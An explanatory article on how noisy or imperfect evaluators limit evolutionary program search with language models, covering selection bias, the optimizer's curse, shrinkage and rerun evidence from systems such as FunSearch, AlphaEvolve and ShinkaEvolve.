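# How evaluator strength limits evolutionary AI search: telling real improvement from noise

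## What does an evaluator do in evolutionary search with language models?

Evolutionary search with language models improves computer programs by repeated trial and selection. A large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) writes a changed version of an existing program. Separate code, called the evaluator, runs the new version and scores it. Versions that score well become the starting points for the model's next attempts. Researchers have used the method to find mathematical objects, rules for scheduling jobs in data centres, and faster code for AI chips.

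The evaluator runs each candidate, which is a program or other object that the search proposes, and returns a score. A single project can go through a million candidates, and nobody reads most of them, so which ones survive depends on their scores. If the evaluator scores the worse of two programs higher, the search builds on the worse one.

The method in its current form comes from Google DeepMind. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which evolves one short Python function. It is meant for problems whose answers are easy to evaluate but hard to find. In one result, only 4 of 140 runs found a set of 512 points on an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, larger than any such set known before.

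*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes FunSearch's successor. The system rewrites whole code files, uses thousands of model samples where FunSearch used millions, and can spend hours on one evaluation. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 algorithm uses. Google Cloud has since turned AlphaEvolve into a product.

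### One cycle of the search

Take a problem that several of these systems have worked on: place 26 circles inside a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A candidate is a program that outputs 26 centres and 26 radii. One cycle goes like this:

1. **Choose parents.** The system draws a few earlier programs from its database, favouring high scores. FunSearch splits its population into separate islands and picks one. It then groups the programs there by their scores, and picks a group with probability proportional to $\exp(s/T)$, where $s$ is the group's score and $T$ controls how strongly high scores win out. Within the group it favours shorter programs.
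2. **Write a change.** The language model receives the chosen programs, usually with their scores, and a request for something better. AlphaEvolve's model typically answers with a passage of code to find and a passage to put in its place.
3. **Run the child.** The system applies the edit and executes the result. One sample program in *Escher-Loop* (2026), which describes a later system of the same family, starts from staggered rows of 5, 5, 6, 5 and 5 circles and then adjusts them in several phases.
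4. **Score it.** The evaluator checks that every circle lies inside the square and that no two overlap. If the packing passes, the score is the sum of the radii.
5. **Store it.** The program and its score go into the database, and the cycle starts again. FunSearch throws away programs that crash, run out of time or output something invalid.

The best packing on this problem before AlphaEvolve had a sum of about 2.634, and AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586276. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.63598283 for ShinkaEvolve, an open-source variant, and 2.63598308 for its own system, which used a single small open model.

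Often the evolved program is itself a search. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. When they only wanted a good construction, they gave each program the best construction so far and a fixed time budget (say, 100 seconds), then scored the program by the best construction it found. If such a program makes random moves, its score can vary between runs. In circle packing, for example, a second run may end in a different packing, even though the score of any given packing is fixed. This variation matters if the goal is a program that packs circles reliably, but not if the goal is only a good packing, which can be saved once found.

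### What the evaluator has to provide

The user writes the evaluator. Novikov and colleagues require AlphaEvolve users to supply a function that maps a solution to one or more numbers, and tasks that need manual experimentation are out of scope. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* requires a program to score every candidate without human involvement. It also requires that the score rise whenever the solution really gets better, and that the same candidate get the same score each time. The score can come from a formula, a timed run of the code, a simulation, or a test on data that the candidate has not used.

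When people aren't involved during the search, they have to do their work before it starts. For the mathematical problems, Georgiev and colleagues report that preparation usually took no more than a few hours. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, subject experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer the system toward valid solutions. The two figures are probably compatible, because most practical problems, unlike packing problems, don't come with a written definition of success.

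Google Cloud's advice on incorrect candidates also leaves much to the user's judgement. *Quantify the optimization target* recommends correctness as a hard gate, so a wrong answer gets a failure score however fast or efficient it is. *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit for programs that pass some of their tests, and soft penalties even for hard constraints, because a bare pass or fail doesn't show the search which failing programs are closer to correct. However, partial credit can reward a program that is fast because it is wrong, which a hard gate prevents.

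One solution is to grade failures but keep all their scores below those of successes. Wang and colleagues do roughly this. They give −0.4 to a response with no edit, −0.3 to an edit that changes nothing, −0.2 to a program that yields no solution, and −0.1 to an invalid packing. A valid packing scores the sum of its radii.

### Three ways for the score to be wrong

What the user wants from a candidate is its true quality. The evaluator returns only a measured score, and the two differ:

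measured score = true quality + systematic error + random error

The random error, or noise, is the part that changes when the same candidate goes through the same evaluation again. The systematic error stays put. It helps to split it in two, because the parts have different remedies. For a candidate $c$, a set of tests $T$ and a single run $r$,

$$S(c,T,r) = Q(c) + G(c) + D(c,T) + \varepsilon(c,T,r).$$

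Here $S$ is the measured score and $Q$ is the true quality. $G$ is the average score the candidate would get over unlimited tests of the same kind, minus $Q$. $D$ is how far the candidate's average score on the particular set $T$, taken over many reruns, is from that long-run average. $\varepsilon$ is the remaining difference in a single run's score.

Averaging $R$ independent runs divides the typical size of the **noise ($\varepsilon$)** by $\sqrt{R}$. Novikov and colleagues evaluated their matrix-multiplication programs from several random starting points and scored both the best result and the share of starts that reached it.

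**Test-set error ($D$)** comes from scoring on one fixed sample of tests. Rerunning the same tests doesn't reduce it, but fresh tests expose it. When Novikov and colleagues evolved a rule for dividing up large matrix multiplications on Google's chips, they collected realistic input sizes from users, used half for the search, and held out the other half to check that the rule generalized. The check matters because a rule can do well on one half and badly on the other. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) rescored programs for a set of programming-contest problems on the contest's private tests. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve had raised its public score but lowered its private score by 1,610 rating points.

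A **specification gap** is a difference between what the evaluator checks and what the user wants, and $G$ is the error it causes for a given candidate. More tests of the same kind have the same gap, so closing it requires changing the evaluator. In circle packing, for example, OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, accepts circles that overlap or stick out of the square by up to one millionth. A candidate can increase every radius by half a millionth and still pass, which adds 0.000013 to the sum. This is about fifty times the difference between the ShinkaEvolve and ThetaEvolve results above. Wang and colleagues searched with this tolerance and then shrank their circles slightly so that the packing would also satisfy AlphaEvolve's strict rule.

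They also found typos in the evaluator that AlphaEvolve's developers had published for another problem, an inequality about functions. Correcting the typos changed the optimization problem, so the old and new results were not comparable. Georgiev and colleagues did see candidates score well through loopholes in the checks, but that did not happen in either of these cases.

Even if an evaluator always gives the same candidate the same score, as required, that score can be wrong. Suppose the evaluator simulates random customer arrivals, and the user fixes the random seed so that every candidate faces identical arrivals. Reruns now agree perfectly, but the score still depends on the luck of that one seed. Fixing the seed has moved this error from $\varepsilon$ into $D$, where repetition can't reveal it.

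### Strong and weak evaluators

An evaluator is stronger if it can detect smaller real gains and if its scores keep tracking true quality better when a search optimizes hard for them.

An exact check of a packing is about as strong as evaluators get. Agarwal (2026), in *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square*, wrote out a 26-circle packing to 50 decimal places and treated each decimal as an exact fraction. Staying inside the square takes 4 inequalities per circle, and non-overlap takes one for each of the 325 pairs:

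$$r_i \le x_i \le 1-r_i,\qquad r_i \le y_i \le 1-r_i,\qquad (x_i-x_j)^2+(y_i-y_j)^2 \ge (r_i+r_j)^2.$$

That makes 429 inequalities, and a short script verifies them all in integer arithmetic, without rounding or tolerance. A rerun gives the same answer, so there is no noise. The script checks every condition for a valid packing, not just a sample, so there is no test-set error. If the problem statement matches exactly what the user wants, there is no specification gap. The check can distinguish two packings whose sums differ in the twentieth decimal place.

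The evaluator can do this even when nobody knows the best possible answer. Agarwal's packing has a sum of about 2.63598, and he proves that no packing can have a sum above 2.71692. The exact maximum between these two values is still unknown.

Now a weak one. A developer wants to evolve the instructions that a language model follows when it answers exam questions. The evaluator puts 30 questions to the model, once each, and returns the percentage correct. The model chooses its words partly at random, so it may get a question right today and wrong tomorrow. Say it answers half the questions in the subject correctly 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, for a true average of 60%. Standard sampling arithmetic then gives the typical size (one standard deviation) of each error, in percentage points, if the questions are a random draw:

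| Evaluation | Answers needed | Noise | Test-set error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 questions, once each | 30 | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| 30 questions, 100 times each | 3,000 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| 3,000 questions, once each | 3,000 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Two candidates scored on the same 30 questions share some of the test-set error, which helps when comparing them, but each score has its own noise. With the evaluator in the first row, a child that is truly 3 points better than its parent on those questions will score below the parent in about one comparison in three. Luck matters more when the search picks the top score out of hundreds. None of the three evaluators narrows the specification gap. If the developer wants sound explanations but the evaluator only marks the final answer, it will miss a bad explanation whether it uses 30 questions or 3,000.

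The last two rows use the same number of model answers but differ a good deal in strength, so strength is distinct from the number of answers used. It is also distinct from speed. A laptop can quickly check the 429 inequalities, which are a strong test, whereas a slow, expensive trial with a handful of people can be very weak. Speed mostly determines how many candidates a search can try. FunSearch needed evaluations of at most 20 minutes on one processor, AlphaEvolve can use on the order of 100 compute-hours per candidate if it spreads them over many machines, and Google Cloud advises its customers to keep evaluations near ten minutes.

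Besides being correct, a strong evaluator has to show which failed attempts came closer to succeeding. A formal proof checker rejects every false proof (barring bugs), but it returns only pass or fail, so it can't rank the failures. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope for this reason. Georgiev and colleagues ran into a milder version of the problem with a puzzle about arranging cylinders so that they all touch. They could have counted the touching cylinders, but a score based on the distances between them, which changes slightly with every small adjustment, made the search faster and more successful.

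Novikov and colleagues and Google Cloud both recommend an evaluation cascade for objectives that take a lot of compute to evaluate. Every candidate gets a quick check, and only the promising ones get the full evaluation. The quick check is also an evaluator with its own errors, so if it scores a good candidate too low, that candidate never gets the full evaluation.

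## Why does choosing the highest noisy score favour luck?

Suppose three programs are equally good, and the evaluator adds to each score a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is unbiased, since over many reruns it would average out at the program's true quality. But the highest of the three scores is 0.85 too high on average, because the top-scoring program has usually had a lucky run.

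In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem and described how it affects analysts who rank projects by estimated value. A similar problem in auctions is the winner's curse, in which the lowest bidder for a contract is often the one who underestimated the cost. Both are forms of selection bias, in which the highest measured score among many tends to overstate true quality.

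The bias shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. If the true qualities of the three programs are spaced one standard deviation of noise apart, the best program gets the top score 73% of the time, and the top score is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average. If they are spaced three standard deviations apart, the best program gets the top score 98% of the time, and the average error falls to 0.07. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which changed the 0.22 in their original paper to 0.54.

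Picking the top score may still be the right decision even though the estimate is too optimistic, as Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse*. If every score has the same amount of noise, the candidate with the highest score also has the highest expected true quality. But an evolutionary search has a further problem if it reuses the winner's inflated score as the score that later candidates must beat.

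### How much of the winning score is real

Suppose a search produces $n$ changed versions of a program. Their true gains over the parent follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $t$. The evaluator scores each version once, with independent normal noise of standard deviation $s$. The measured gain of version $i$ is then

$$S_i = Q_i + \varepsilon_i,\qquad Q_i \sim N(0,t^2),\quad \varepsilon_i \sim N(0,s^2).$$

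The two parts are independent, so their variances add, and measured gains have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$. Let $m(n)$ be the expected highest value among $n$ draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The winner's expected measured gain is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[S_{\text{best}}] = m(n)\,\sqrt{t^2+s^2}.$$

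To find the real part, we need the average true gain of a version that scored $S$. For normal distributions, true gain and noise contribute to the score in proportion to their variances:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S] = \frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2}\,S.$$

This holds for every version, including the winner. Multiplying the two results gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{best}}] = m(n)\,\frac{t^2}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}}.$$

*What is the value of experimentation & measurement?* (Liu and Chamberlain, 2019) derives the same expressions for companies choosing among product ideas.

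Now take $t = 0.5$ points and $s = 2$ points, so the noise is four times as large as the typical real difference. Only $0.25/4.25$, or about 6%, of a measured gain is real. The best of 100 candidates shows a gain of about 5.2 points, of which 0.3 is real. This is a harsh example. McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, put the inflation from scoring each candidate once at only 5–7% in a search over small coding models.

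The same 100 evaluations could go to fewer candidates, with several runs of each. Averaging $R$ runs divides $s$ by $\sqrt{R}$, and the formulas then give:

| Candidates | Runs of each | Winner's measured gain | Winner's real gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 5.17 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 2 | 3.37 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.91 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.24 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

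Ten candidates with ten runs each give a real gain of 0.48 points, more than 1.5 times the gain from 100 candidates with one run each. Going from 100 candidates to 10 lowers $m(n)$ by 39%, but the cleaner scores raise the real gain per unit of $m(n)$ by a factor of 2.6. Adding candidates helps less than repeating runs here because $m(n)$ grows slowly. Even 10,000 candidates scored once each would give a real gain of only 0.47 points, despite using 100 times as many runs.

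The measured column is a poor guide to which row is best because it is highest where the noise is worst. Liu and Chamberlain call this a common pitfall. If the evaluator ran all 100 candidates ten times each, the winner's measured gain would drop from 5.17 to 2.02 points, while its real gain would rise from 0.30 to 0.78. Comparing the two searches by their reported best scores would therefore favour the worse one.

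With a less noisy evaluator, it is better to score many candidates once than a few repeatedly. If $s$ is 0.25 instead of 2, 100 candidates scored once give a real gain of 1.12 points, while ten candidates scored ten times give 0.76. Repeated scoring is better when noise is large compared with the real differences between candidates.

Multiplying a measured gain by $t^2/(t^2+s^2)$ corrects the bias on average, if $t$ and $s$ are right. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian version of it. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) applied a correction of this kind to eight rounds of live tests on a chatbot's instructions. The correction cut the estimated gain in next-day return visits from 29.4% to 13.2%.

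Shrinkage depends on $t$, which is usually unknown. We can estimate $t^2$ by subtracting $s^2$ from the variance of the measured scores, which in the example gives 4.25 − 4 = 0.25. But the variance of 100 scores is uncertain by about 0.6, so we can't distinguish 0.25 from zero using one round of the search. When all scores are equally noisy, shrinkage also leaves the ranking within a round unchanged, so it corrects the estimate of how good the winner is without finding a better winner.

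### What changes when the assumptions fail

**The average edit may do harm.** The derivation sets the average true gain to zero, which is optimistic once a program is well tuned. If the average edit instead lowers the true score by 1 point, the expected measured and true gains both drop by 1. The best of 100 candidates then measures about 4.2 points better than its parent but is really 0.7 points worse. With ten candidates and ten runs each, the winner is still really 0.5 points worse. With perfect measurement, the best of the 100 would be a real improvement of about 0.25 points.

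**Noise may differ between candidates.** The highest score is then not always the best bet. With $t$ still at 0.5, a candidate with a measured gain of 1 point under noise of 0.5 has an expected true gain of 0.5 points. A candidate with a measured gain of 3 points under noise of 2 has an expected true gain of only 0.18 points, so the lower-scoring candidate is the better bet. *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (2022) ranks options by expected true value, which takes each one's noise into account. A search that ranks by raw score will tend to favour programs whose results vary a lot between runs.

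**Errors may not be independent.** If a slow machine adds two seconds to every candidate's running time, the ranking stays the same. Liu and Chamberlain's formula for the winner's true value doesn't contain the average error, so a specification gap that raises every score equally doesn't harm selection, but one that raises some scores more than others does. Test-set error that differs between candidates also inflates the top score, as noise does. Reruns don't remove this error, so the gains from repetition in the table come only from reducing noise.

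**True gains may not be normally distributed.** Suppose 99 edits in 100 do nothing, one in 100 adds 10 points, and $s$ is still 2. A candidate that scores 8 points above its parent is then about 95% likely to be a real improvement, so its expected true gain is about 9.5 points. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance would give an expected true gain of only about 1.7 points. A very high score is therefore more credible in fields where rare breakthroughs happen. Liu and Chamberlain cite collections of thousands of e-commerce and marketing experiments in which the measured effects had heavy tails, meaning extreme values occurred more often than under a normal distribution.

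Heavy tails in the noise make a very high score more likely to be a lucky run. In the extreme case of Cauchy noise, averaging doesn't help, because the mean of many runs varies as much as a single run.

### How an old lucky score affects later rounds

Many searches use a keep-if-better rule, replacing the current best candidate only when a new one scores higher. Zhu and colleagues use this rule and write that including the current best among the options "ensures the prompt never regresses." With a noisy evaluator, the prompt's true quality can still fall even though its stored score cannot.

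Suppose a search tries 700 edits and none of them makes any difference. The evaluator scores the original program once and each edited version once, which gives 701 scores with the same distribution. By symmetry, the $k$th score has a chance of $1/k$ of being the highest so far. The first score is the starting point and doesn't count as an improvement, so the expected number of edits that the rule keeps is

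$$\frac12+\frac13+\cdots+\frac1{701} = H_{701}-1 \approx 6.1,$$

where $H_{701}$ is the sum of $1/k$ from $k=1$ to 701.

The number of false improvements doesn't depend on the size of the noise or the shape of its distribution, as long as there are no ties. An evaluator without noise would give all 701 versions the same score, and the rule would keep no edits. About two of the six false improvements arrive in the first ten edits, two more by the hundredth, and the last two in the remaining 600. The best score therefore rises quickly and then levels off, much as it would in a search where real improvements were becoming rarer. With $s = 2$, the best score ends up about 6.3 points above the program's true quality.

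Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, define this curve as the running best, the highest score up to a given iteration. It never falls, and it rises even without noise because the best of many different candidates really is better than the best of a few. Its shape alone therefore can't separate luck from progress. On a task with random workloads, Oved and colleagues re-evaluated the best program from each run before comparing search methods. This removes the luck from the final score, but the original scores have already guided the search.

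An inflated record also keeps out real improvements. Suppose noise raised the current best program's stored score by $2s$, and a new candidate is truly better by $1s$. The candidate needs a lucky error of more than $1s$ to beat the stored score, which happens about 16% of the time. If the evaluator scores both programs once more, the better one scores higher about 76% of the time.

Luck of that size is normal after a large round. In the earlier example, the winner of 100 candidates has a stored gain of 5.17 points, of which 4.87 (about $2.4s$) is luck. Suppose this winner has 100 children, of which ten are truly 1 point better than it and 90 are equally good. If the winner's luck is exactly average, each of the ten has a 2.7% chance of beating the stored score, and each of the 90 has a 0.75% chance. On average, 0.27 better children and 0.67 equally good ones beat it per round. In about 39%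 of such rounds no child beats it, and a child that does is more likely to be equally good than truly better.

Measuring both programs afresh makes the comparison fair, but an edit that does nothing now wins half the time. A search would therefore accept about 350 of the 700 useless edits, instead of the six that beat the old inflated score. These edits only clutter the program, but slightly harmful ones would be accepted nearly as often.

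One remedy is to accept a candidate only if it wins by a minimum margin. *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments* (Jin and Branke, 2005) traces this idea through earlier work on noisy evolution. If each program gets only one fresh run and the margin is $2s$, about 55 of the 700 useless edits still pass, and a candidate that is truly better by $1s$ passes only 24% of the time. Rejecting more useless edits while accepting more real improvements takes repeated runs as well as a margin.

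### When a large population averages out the noise

Researchers studied evolution under noisy scores for decades before language models wrote the candidates, and some of their results are reassuring. The standard setting is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and makes each new generation by mixing and altering the better ones. Jin and Branke describe how a large population can do implicit averaging without running any candidate twice. Such a population contains many similar candidates, so if one good candidate has an unlucky run, a close relative may have a lucky one and preserve the features they share.

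For some selection rules the averaging is exact in the limit. Boltzmann selection is FunSearch's exponential rule applied to single candidates: one with measured score $S$ becomes a parent with probability proportional to $\exp(S/T)$, so a smaller $T$ means harder selection. With normal noise, the average weight of candidates with true quality $Q$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{S/T}\mid Q\right] = e^{Q/T}\,e^{s^2/(2T^2)}.$$

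The second factor is the same at every level of quality, so it cancels when the weights are normalised into probabilities. Good candidates therefore get the same share of the offspring as they would without noise. In *Noisy fitness evaluation in genetic algorithms and the dynamics of learning*, Rattray and Shapiro reach this conclusion for infinite populations and stress that the effects of finite population size are fundamental.

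The number of candidates needed to average out the noise depends heavily on how strongly the search selects. For a group of equally good candidates, reducing the random error in their average weight to 10% takes about 28 candidates under weak selection ($T = 2s$) and about 5,400 under strong selection ($T = s/2$). Strong selection needs more because it gives most of the weight to a few lucky scores. Always taking the single highest score is the limit of strong selection, and it does no averaging.

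FunSearch applies the rule to groups of programs with the same scores, so ten programs that share a score are together no more likely to be chosen than one program with that score would be. If noise gives one of several identical programs a higher score, that program goes into its own group. The limit result therefore doesn't apply directly to FunSearch.

Noise also slows evolution when it is moving in the right direction. In tournament selection, the search draws a few candidates at random and selects the one with the highest score. Miller and Goldberg's *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise* models the strength of this selection with the same statistics of the highest draw used in $m(n)$. By the formula for the winner's real gain, noise multiplies the progress from one tournament by $t/\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$. With $t = 0.5$ and $s = 2$, this factor is 0.24, so the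 population improves at about a quarter of its noise-free pace.

Classical results conflict on whether a fixed budget should go to a larger population or to more runs per candidate. Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette (1988), in *Genetic Algorithms in Noisy Environments*, showed that less accurate evaluations can sometimes make the search more efficient, and supported this with a case study on aligning digital images. Jin and Branke contrast such findings with Beyer's theoretical work on a simple test problem, in which more runs per candidate worked better than more offspring.

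Part of the disagreement comes from how a search uses its winners. Jin and Branke report that a larger parent population beats repeated runs when each child starts from the average of several parents, given a suitable ratio of parents to offspring. Averaging parents also averages their luck, whereas a search that continues from one winner keeps all of that winner's luck. A language model shown several programs may combine their ideas, but it doesn't average them arithmetically, so it's unclear how much of this benefit carries over.

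In *Dynamic Control of Genetic Algorithms in a Noisy Environment*, Aizawa and Wah limit the advice to score each candidate once to cases where generating a new candidate takes almost no computation. A classical genetic algorithm may generate one by changing a few symbols in a string. The newer systems have to call a language model, so scoring the same candidate again takes relatively less computation.

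Implicit averaging also needs candidates that have something in common. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExpEvolve*, give a theorem that makes this precise for normal noise. Suppose there are $K$ candidates, and the search has to find one within $\Delta$ of the best with a failure probability of at most $\delta$. If the candidates are unrelated, the number of evaluations must grow at least in proportion to

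$$K\,\frac{s^2}{\Delta^2}\,\log\frac1\delta.$$

If instead each candidate's quality is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and the search covers those features well, a number proportional to

$$d\,\frac{s^2}{\Delta^2}\,\log\frac K\delta$$

is enough. With a thousand programs built from ten design choices, every run is then evidence about choices that hundreds of other programs share. The assumptions are strong, because real programs rarely have qualities that add up neatly, and the search usually doesn't know the relevant features in advance. Chen and colleagues have a language model look for them in programs that it has already scored.

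Goldberg, Deb and Clark, in *Genetic Algorithms, Noise, and the Sizing of Populations*, derive an equation for how large a population must be for the search to recognize good building blocks, which are pieces that recur across many candidates. The equation can include evaluator noise, which raises the required size.

Searches with language models often use much smaller populations than these results require. Oved and colleagues ran OpenEvolve with a population of 40, and Chen and colleagues allowed 200 programs per search. A population of 40 would be enough for the weaker of the two Boltzmann settings above if all 40 programs were equally good, but it is far too small for the stronger one. A program database also keeps lucky scores, so a program that received one can remain a favoured parent for the rest of the search. In a genetic algorithm that replaces its whole population every generation,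 a lucky score disappears with the candidate that received it, and the children get scores of their own.

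## How much of the improvement reported in real searches is noise?

Few searches report enough reruns to show how much of their improvement is noise. When researchers have rerun the winners, the scores have usually fallen, and in one case one search method's apparent lead over another disappeared. The best measurements come from searches for programs that call language models, because the models' random choices affect every score.

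### A search for ways to answer maths questions

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared three ways of searching for a scaffold, a program that decides how to call a language model and what to do with its answers. The scaffolds had to solve problems from the AIME, an American maths competition with 30 questions a year. Each could call GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, up to ten times per question.

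ShinkaEvolve ran for 75 generations and scored about 60 scaffolds. ADAS, an earlier system for designing agents, ran for 30 generations with up to 90 evaluations. The third method, random sampling, used a model to generate 50 scaffolds independently and kept the one with the highest score. The evaluator ran each scaffold on the AIME 2024 questions three times, so each validation score came from 90 answers. The final test used AIME 2025.

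All three winners lost more than 10 percentage points between validation and test. Gideoni and colleagues compared them with a majority vote, a handwritten scaffold that runs each question five or ten times and returns the most common answer. The majority vote lost about 5 points and beat all three winners on the test.

The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would explain the majority vote's drop. GPT-4.1-nano may also have been trained on the 2024 questions, since its knowledge cutoff is June 2024. But selection probably accounts for the evolved scaffolds' additional drop of 5 points or more, unless they were unusually sensitive to these differences. Selection favors scaffolds that had lucky runs as well as those that fit the 30 validation questions well.

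Could luck alone be that large? Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it would take more than 60 passes through AIME 2025 to get the standard deviation of a majority vote's accuracy down to 0.5 points. Noise falls with the square root of the number of passes, so with three passes it is about

$$0.5\sqrt{60/3}\approx 2.2 \text{ points}.$$

The highest score among 50 equally good scaffolds would be about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, or 5 points too high. This only roughly matches the unexplained part of the drop, because luck would inflate the top score less if the scaffolds differed in true quality, and other scaffolds' scores may be more or less noisy than a majority vote's.

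Rerunning the winners on the same questions separates the effect of luck from that of overfitting to those questions. Across ten re-evaluations, their accuracy on AIME 2024 was lower than the search had recorded, so part of the drop was due to noise.

Random sampling had seemed to do best of the three methods, but when each scaffold was re-evaluated with ten runs, it was indistinguishable from ShinkaEvolve. One run of the ShinkaEvolve scaffold had a 0.49 chance of outscoring one run of the random sampling scaffold, counting ties as half (the "probability of improvement"). When Gideoni and colleagues gave promising scaffolds extra runs in an evaluation cascade, random sampling found one that did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers. Random sampling had probably been producing better scaffolds than the ones it selected using noisy scores.

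### Small models that write code

McAndrews searched for pipelines of small language models that write a Python function, run it against tests, and revise it if it fails. The 20 pipelines in each generation all attempted the same 25 problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming exercises. The next generation got a different 25. After the search, McAndrews ran the champions on all 164 problems, first once and then five times.

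The 5–7% inflation figure mentioned earlier comes from comparing the single runs with the five-run averages. The best champion solved 106 problems in its single run and 98.2 on average, a drop of about 5 percentage points.

However, selection by the search can't be the whole explanation, because three hand-built configurations dropped too. One of them, a single model with no pipeline, went from 82 problems to 76.6. Without selection, a single run is about as likely to land below its average as above it. All four single runs landed above, by 1.5 to 2.5 times the run-to-run standard deviation, which is unlikely to be chance. Something else probably raised the single-run scores, such as selective reporting or a change in the setup. The 5–7% is therefore a poor estimate of the search's selection bias.

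Scores fell much further between the search and the full benchmark. In one search, the best score was 22 out of 25 (88%), but the champion solved only 57% of the full set on average. In another, the best score was 21 out of 25 (84%), and the champion averaged 60%. A pipeline that solves 60% of problems would solve 15 out of 25 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.4, so the best score among 100 such pipelines would be about 21 by chance alone. These drops combine noise with test-set error. The first search also didn't balance its batches for difficulty, so its score of 22 may have come from an easy batch.

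The search with the lower best score produced the better champion. Its lead of 4.4 problems out of 164 was about twice the standard error of a difference between two five-run averages, which is suggestive but could still be chance. Either way, a difference of one problem out of 25 is almost no evidence of which champion is better.

McAndrews also ran a search with the temperature set to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token (a word or part of a word), and at zero it should always pick the most likely one. The champion averaged only 89.8 problems over the five final runs. But those runs used the temperatures that evolution had assigned to the pipeline instead of the zero used during the search, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing randomness helps.

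### Rerunning the same agent

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the noise. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much an agent's score varies without any search. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that an agent has to fix, with automated tests to check each fix. They ran all 12 combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times each, for 60,000 attempts in total.

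The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. For one agent, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 when the temperature was set to zero.

The remaining randomness comes from details such as rounding and how a server groups requests. These can change one token, and every later token depends on it. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens of reasoning were identical. One run then searched a single file and the other a whole directory, and only the second solved the task.

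On a single task, the spread can be enormous. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in business software, includes a case where the same agent scored anywhere from 0 to 0.679 on the same task, even though the software started in an identical state each time. Averaging over 500 tasks hides most of this, but few searches can afford 500 tasks per candidate. With 30 tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified, a standard deviation of 1.5 points would become

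$$1.5\sqrt{500/30}\approx 6.1 \text{ points}.$$

The highest-scoring of 20 equally good agents would then appear about 11 points better than the average one, or about 3 points better with all 500 tasks.

*SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of one agent on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, all scoring between 17.3% and 18.7%. Their standard deviation is about 0.5 points, smaller than the median that Bjarnason and colleagues found, but these runs probably fell closer together than usual. The agent solved 17.94% of tasks in one attempt and 23.89% in at least one of two attempts. If $p$ is the chance of solving a given task, these two figures are the averages of $p$ and $2p-p^2$. Their difference, 5.95%, is the average of $p(1-p)$, which is the average variance of a single pass-or-fail result. The expected standard deviation over 300 tasks is therefore $\sqrt{0.0595/300}$, or about 1.4 points,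 close to Bjarnason and colleagues' median.

Detecting small gains through this much noise is expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs needed for each agent is roughly

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2s^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of one run. With $s=1.5$ points, a 2-point gain takes 9 runs per agent and a 1-point gain takes 36, which agrees with the table that Bjarnason and colleagues provide. For two agents and 500 tasks, 36 runs each means 36,000 attempts. And this is enough only for one comparison chosen in advance, not for finding the best of many candidates.

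### The mixed case of autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a program in which an AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model. Each edited version of the code trains a model for five minutes. The evaluator then measures how well the model predicts validation text, in bits per byte (lower is better). According to VentureBeat, the agent keeps an edit if the score improves. This rule doesn't account for how much the score would vary between runs of the same code.

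In one two-day run on a 12-layer model, the agent tried about 700 edits and found about 20 improvements. If all 700 edits had been useless, about six would have set false records under this rule, by the earlier calculation. But subtracting six from 20 doesn't give the number of real improvements, because many of the other edits were probably harmful, and harmful edits are less likely to set records by luck.

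Shorter runs kept a larger share of their edits. Garry's List describes an early run that kept 15 of 83 edits, and a user writing for O'Reilly reports keeping 9 of 40. We can't tell from the falling share how many edits were real improvements, because record scores set by luck also become rarer as a run goes on.

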